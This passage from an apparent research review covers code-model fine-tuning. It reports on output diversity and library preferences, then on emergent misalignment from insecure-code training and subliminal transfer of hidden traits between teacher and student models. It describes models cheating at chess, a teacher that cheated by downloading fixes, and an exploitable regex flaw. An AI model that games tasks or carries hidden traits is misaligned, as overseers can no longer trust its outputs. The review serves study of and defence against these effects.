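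KITE beat human data alone by 0.7 to 1.0 points on average. In an extended run with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, scores rose for nine rounds, by less each time. On Llama 3 8B, removing the focus on weak skills lowered the score by 2.0 points, whereas removing the unusual sampling lowered it by only 0.3. Targeting weak skills therefore mattered much more than varying the questions. Luo and colleagues did not measure the separate skills again after KITE, so they have not shown that it reverses the polarisation.

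### Counting only programs that run

A base model's programs can look diverse because many are broken in different ways. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore counted only valid programs. They wrote 108 open-ended tasks, each describing an input but not what to do with it, and sampled 32 programs per task from Llama models at different stages of tuning. A program is valid if it runs on every test input and returns something. Two programs count as the same if they return the same outputs.

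Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models produced more distinct valid programs than SFT models, but repeated themselves more among the valid ones. The advantage came mainly from reinforcement learning, and DPO's lead over SFT was small enough to be chance. For example, suppose two models generate 32 programs each. If the SFT model writes 12 valid programs, of which 10 are distinct, and the preference-tuned model writes 28, of which 14 are distinct, then the preference-tuned model scores higher, 14/32 against 10/32, although half of its valid programs are repeats.

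This does not conflict with the KITE results, because these models had not gone through repeated rounds of training on their own questions. For someone generating training data, the count of distinct valid programs is more useful, since a filter will discard the broken ones. But the paper's pairwise version of the score is flawed because it treats a valid and an invalid program as different. As a result, 16 identical working programs and 16 broken ones would score 0.52, whereas 32 identical working programs would score 0.

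Comparing outputs also misses differences in method, since `max`, a loop and recursion all return the same word. Measures that compare the code itself can give opposite results about whether programs have become more alike. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports two such measures for correct programs on two code benchmarks. From SFT to DPO, the distance between embeddings fell from 0.167 to 0.113 on one benchmark and from 0.179 to 0.118 on the other, while the difference between syntax trees rose from 0.591 to 0.674 and from 0.683 to 0.777.

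*DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) sampled 50 C++ solutions to each of 1,000 contest problems from 24 models and used the Vendi score to compare their diversity with that of human solutions. The human solutions scored 14.27, and the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 4.84. Prompting methods designed to produce different solutions reached about 70% of the human level, which suggests that the models can apply many methods they rarely use. However, the embedding model behind the score separates similar from different pairs only moderately well. The human solutions also came from many people, while each set of model solutions came from one model.

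Variety is useful when several programs vote on an answer, because the vote corrects a mistake only if most of the programs do not share it. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had agents write 48 versions of one program and ran each on a million inputs. Many failures coincided, often where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. Voting among three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Mixing models helps, but according to *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), the variety it adds is mostly superficial.

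### Libraries and programming languages

Models also favour particular tools. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, gave eight models 525 BigCodeBench tasks without naming a library. NumPy, a library for numerical work, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions did not use it. The researchers also asked the models to write the initial code for five projects for which Python is a poor choice, such as a low-latency trading platform. The models used Python in 58% of cases and never used Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety. The languages they recommended as best only weakly predicted the ones they then used, so the preference does not come simply from not knowing the alternatives.

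Each model in Twist and colleagues' study used 32 to 39 libraries, which they consider a sign of narrowness. The reference solutions to the same tasks used 34, so the models were no narrower than the benchmark. The study also didn't test any base models, and a preference for Python and NumPy could easily come from the code in base training.

By contrast, in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2025) found imports of 3,988 different external libraries in 26,760 code changes that coding agents proposed for real projects. They suggest that a project's context widens an agent's choices. But only 1.3% of the changes added a new dependency, so much of this variety probably reflects libraries the projects' developers had already chosen.

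### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy for the infilling loss is to put infilling examples in the tuning data. Hui and colleagues included a small share of them in Qwen2.5-Coder's tuning data, but the tuned 14B model still lost 18 points on HumanEval Infilling. Qwen's models lost much less than DeepSeek's on SAFIM, which may be partly due to these examples, but the two families differ in many other ways. The million examples in *From Output to Evaluation* worked far better, but that study tested only infilling, so it does not show whether the models could still follow other requests.

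Sun and colleagues instead taught base models to accept an instruction while infilling. They added a marked section for the instruction to the usual format, so that a programmer could write a comment such as `#! skip empty names` at the gap. They trained on about 123,000 code samples from OSS-Instruct and Evol-Instruct datasets, with GPT-4.1 describing the missing lines. On their version of HumanEval Infilling, Qwen 7B's score with instructions rose from 91.0% to 95.8%, while its score without them stayed at about 76%. Both the separate section and its position mattered. Training with the same instructions as ordinary comments lowered the score with instructions to 88.5%, and placing the section before all the code lowered the score without instructions to 60.3%.

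Developers can also run a base model for completion and a tuned one for chat. This avoids the tax, but Sun and colleagues point out that a second model adds delay and cannot reuse the first one's stored computations. Tuned models also did better at completing methods from a description, so a base model is not clearly the better choice for every task in an editor. Another option is to merge the weights of two specialised models. In *Multi-task Code LLMs* (2026), one merged model, made from a Qwen 7B model for writing code and another for summarising it, scored 2.2% below the specialists on average. The paper does not appear to test merging with infilling.

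Seeding synthetic tasks with real code widens their range of subjects, but there is only indirect evidence that it prevents other losses. In the Magicoder-style retraining, BigCodeBench completion scores held up during the OSS-Instruct stage, which uses such seeds, and fell during the Evol-Instruct stage. The seeds may not explain the difference, because the Evol-Instruct data always came second and had a different teacher model.

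Retaining human data has the clearest rationale, since it keeps supplying answers that selection would remove. All the synthetic methods in the KITE experiments retained it, which may be why none of them collapsed, although the weaker ones still fell short of human data alone. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes training on accepted human solutions to contest problems, which raised the share of one model's outputs that parse as Python from 13.5% to 89.7%. Because the diversity score covers only outputs that parse, that model's scores before and after training cover very different portions of its output.

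## Insecure code and hidden teacher traits

A wider set of programming tests can reveal a loss of skills or variety, but not changes in how a model answers questions about money, medicine or politics. Training on code that contains security flaws has caused such changes, as has training on data that looks harmless to both people and judge models.

### Six thousand answers with unannounced flaws

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues used 6,000 requests for Python code, each with a model-written answer that contains a vulnerability. The user does not ask for the flaw, and the answer does not mention it. The following example is invented, but it has the same flaw as one that Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reproduce in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*:

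```python
import re, requests

TRUSTED = re.compile(r"https://[\w-]+.example.com/")

def fetch_report(url):
    if TRUSTED.match(url):
        return requests.get(url).text
```

An unescaped dot in a regular expression matches any character, so the check accepts `https://evil-example.com/` as well as `https://reports.example.com/`. Anyone who registers `evil-example.com` can get past the check. Replacing the first dot with `\.` would fix this.

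The team tuned several models on this data, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, then asked them open-ended questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. The tuned GPT-4o sometimes gave what researchers call misaligned answers, in which it praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. Among the open models, Qwen2.5-Coder showed the effect most clearly, though less often than GPT-4o.

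The best-known figure for the tuned GPT-4o, 20% misaligned answers, comes from eight questions that the team picked because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the tuned models also differ from jailbroken ones because they can still refuse a direct request for harmful help.

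### What the two controls rule out

Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure answers to the same requests, and these models did not become broadly misaligned. Tuning on thousands of short Python answers is therefore not enough to cause the effect.

In another control, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Models trained on this data did not seem misaligned either, which suggests that the vulnerable code itself matters less than giving it to users who had not asked for it. The researchers' explanation is that answering a teacher's request does not imply bad intentions.

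Later work found that the teaching control could also produce misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching data gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt presented each question as material for a class. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either prompt, and GPT-4o trained on the teaching data reached only 0.3%. In GPT-4.1, at least, the stated purpose limited where the bad behaviour appeared but did not prevent it.

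### A learned villain or closeness to the training data

OpenAI researchers reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) and looked for its cause inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into many separate features. One feature that became more active after tuning responds mainly to speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the tuned models.

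Their explanation is that base training exposes a model to many kinds of character. Making a malicious character more likely is an easy way to make insecure answers more likely, but it also brings out the character's other habits. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and the web documents most closely linked to the features included recurring stories about villains and domination.

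Li and colleagues dispute that the model takes on a generally evil character. They used the untuned model's internal activity to measure how close 822 questions were to the training data. After tuning, the closer questions drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. When they instead told untuned models to be evil, harm had no consistent link with distance. They also found that the same content produced about half as much misalignment when written as code as when written as advice.

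The correlation overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single question, because Li and colleagues averaged harm scores over groups of up to 20 questions and chose the network layer with the best fit. Their result is also compatible with the persona account, since a villain feature could become more active on questions that resemble the training data. Experiments that strengthen or weaken features provide causal evidence, which distance alone cannot. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also found that a model's internal activity before tuning partly predicts which questions will produce misaligned answers afterwards (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026).

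### Mixed replications and partial remedies

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open models with 240 unfinished sentences. They compared each model's insecure-code version with its secure-code version in each of two training runs. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, with 671 and 235 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned in both runs. Three others did so in one run.

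Li and colleagues, however, found that models of around 30 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, gave harmful answers after training on insecure code. Part of the difference may come from the tests, because they chose questions that a model told to be evil had answered harmfully, which makes misalignment more likely to appear.

Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early. In the seven runs that produced misalignment, the last checkpoint without a significant effect had already learned an average of 93% of the task. But the task was writing insecure code, so early stopping leaves a model that behaves better in conversation but still writes vulnerable programs. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

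Later training on good data greatly reduces misalignment on the standard questions. Wang and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's misalignment to 0.1% by training it on about 120 secure programs. In the *Conditional misalignment* experiments, training on 10,000 ordinary chat answers also brought the rate close to zero. The rate was about ten times as high when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, though still low at 0.41%.

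A third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", that explains the bad answers. This is meant to make the model less likely to behave badly when the instruction is absent. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained this way still gave misaligned answers under some harmless prompts, including one that described it as a "truth-seeking AI".

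### How far this applies to ordinary instruction data

Every answer in the insecure dataset has a deliberate security flaw. In ordinary instruction data, only a minority of answers have security flaws, and most of those flaws are accidental. Two experiments with mixed data come closer to ordinary data, but their results seem to conflict.

Wang and colleagues mixed secure and insecure programs in sets of 6,000. Even mild misalignment appeared only when about 75% of the programs were insecure. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure programs with ordinary chat. On plain questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the prompt resembled a coding task, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code, and some misalignment remained when insecure code made up just 5% of the data.

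The coding prompt matters because coding assistants routinely receive such prompts. However, all the code in that mixture was insecure, so the model could have learned to link code with bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues' mixture is more like real instruction data, but they tested the model without coding prompts. Training a model on a mixture of mostly sound code and testing it with coding prompts would answer the question better than either experiment.

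Some of the filtering experiments described earlier trained models only on programs that had failed their tests. Those failures were mostly accidental, so broad misalignment seems unlikely. However, the experiments measured only programming scores and would not have detected it. Preference data for secure coding also contains planted flaws, but the flawed programs are labelled as answers to avoid.

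### A preference hidden in numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues described a stranger effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), in which the training examples have no visible fault. The basic experiment works like this:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls.
2. The teacher continues lists of random-looking numbers.
3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything but numbers in the requested format.
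4. A student that starts from the same model as the teacher is fine-tuned on the rest, without the instruction about owls.

The student then names the owl as its favourite animal more often than a control student trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers. Cloud and colleagues found that code and written-out reasoning can also transmit a trait, and that misalignment can pass from teacher to student in the same way.

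Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) confirmed the basic result in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, but the effect varied widely between traits and models. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, Qwen2.5-7B named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Student models chose some animals less often after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured those animals, and an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model showed almost no effect.

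*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) contains the most relevant replication for code. A teacher model with a preference for cats wrote programs. The team removed every sample containing the word "cat" and used GPT-5.4 nano to search the rest for subtler references, but the student model still acquired the preference.

Skills can also pass through ordinary instruction data. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters answered 11,000 unrelated requests, and the team removed anything about letters or spelling. Training on these answers raised a student's letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. In another experiment, a student learned from the number sequences of a teacher that the researchers had pushed to cheat at chess. The student tried to hack the game in 58.3% of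 episodes, compared with 10.9% for the original model. It learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token, which carry more information than ordinary text.

### One small step towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a result about a single small training step. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher has since moved by a small amount $\Delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix that says how the model's outputs on the training inputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

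$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the training inputs are about. It moves at least partly towards the teacher unless the teacher's change has no effect on the teacher's outputs for those inputs.

A toy model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how training on a teacher's number outputs can pass on a trait. The model's output on number tasks is $a + b$, and its preference for owls is $b$. Both weights start at zero in the teacher and the student. The teacher's $b$ then rises to 0.1, so its number output is also 0.1. Training the student only on numbers, with learning rate $\eta = 0.5$, moves both of its weights to 0.05. The student then matches the teacher's number output and has half the teacher's preference for owls.

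Suppose another student's number output is $a - b$. The same training moves $a$ to 0.05 and $b$ to −0.05, so this student matches the numbers but its preference for owls falls. Matching on the training task transfers the trait only if both models link the task and the trait in the same way, which is why a shared starting point matters.

The theorem does not guarantee that the student keeps moving towards the teacher over the thousands of steps in real training (*Quantum Subliminal Learning*, 2026). Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested this with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The student saw only random noise and copied three teacher outputs unrelated to digits. It still recognised 55.3% of digits, compared with about 10% for guessing.

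The student's updates pointed only very slightly towards better digit recognition, but they did so on 78% of steps. When the researchers removed that component from each update, accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student copied the three outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence for the mechanism in a small network, but the evidence for language models is less direct. Blank and colleagues found that the instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in one main direction, and that the student learns a similar shift. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of the preference it had acquired.

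### Training on a model family's own output

According to *Beyond Owls*, the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model in the original experiments. Later studies found some transfer between different models, but either the transfer was weak or the data may have contained faint traces of the trait's meaning.

Several code pipelines use teachers from the student's own family, partly because models seem to learn best from text like their own. The risk of passing on hidden traits depends on how closely the two models' starting weights match. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student have different weights, though they probably share much of their training data. In *SelfCodeAlign*, a base model learned from its own answers, so the teacher had undergone no extra training that could pass on a new trait, although its prompts could still bias the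 answers.

Qwen3-Coder-Next looks closer to the risky case, because one of its specialist teachers had learned to cheat by downloading the real fixes. If the final model started from the same checkpoint as the specialists, some tendency to cheat could in principle pass to it through runs that contain no cheating. This is an inference from the experiments above, and no published test shows that it happened.

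The training method also affects the risk. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect depends on LoRA, which reduces the computation needed for tuning by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) corrected this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. With 25,800 examples, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. But with 500,000 different examples, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly. Avoiding LoRA therefore does not make a large synthetic dataset safe.

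Feng and colleagues also tested DPO, using preference pairs selected to favour a hidden trait. Raising $\beta$ from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened the transfer, even though a larger $\beta$ holds the model closer to its reference. The team reported results at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer in each setting, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to a typical run.

### What the usual filters would catch

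The filters in earlier sections check whether code is correct and well written. The table shows how they would probably handle `fetch_report` and a sound program from a teacher that has a hidden trait. Only the last row is based on experiments. The others are inferred from how each filter works.

| Filter | Unannounced security flaw | Hidden trait in sound code |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax check | Misses it | Misses it |
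| Unit tests | Catch it only if a test includes an attack | Miss it |
| Checklist scored by a model | Catches it if the model spots the flaw | Probably misses it |
| Security scanner | Catches it if a rule covers the pattern | Misses it |
| Search for references to the trait | Does not apply | Missed it, in code and in numbers |

The insecure `fetch_report` would pass a test with one trusted address and one unrelated address. Alibaba's checklist has no criterion for security, although a scoring model might count the flaw as a logical error. A security scanner suits this problem best. Wang and colleagues saw only mild misalignment when three quarters of the programs were insecure and the rest were secure, so a scanner that misses some flaws could still help if enough secure programs remain in the data. However, misalignment that appears only with coding prompts might persist.

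Hidden traits are much harder to filter out because every example can be correct. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate numbers generated by a panda-loving teacher from ordinary ones, and it did barely better than chance. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that five tokens per sequence carry about two thirds of the measured signal for a love of owls. But finding those tokens requires comparing their probabilities with and without a prompt about owls, so an auditor would have to guess the trait first.

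Changing the data may work better than inspecting it. Shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the answers destroys the signal, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026). But Blank and colleagues found that a teacher with a preference can pass it on through its own paraphrases, so the model that rewrites the data must not have the trait. Using a teacher from a model family unrelated to the student's should also reduce the risk, though the student may not learn as well.

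A developer can also test the student directly by training a control model on an ordinary teacher's answers and asking both models about subjects other than code. The test should include the prompts used in training, because a trait can appear less often without them. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, one student named the wolf as its favourite animal 50.4% of the time with the system prompt from its training and 12.9% of the time with an empty one.
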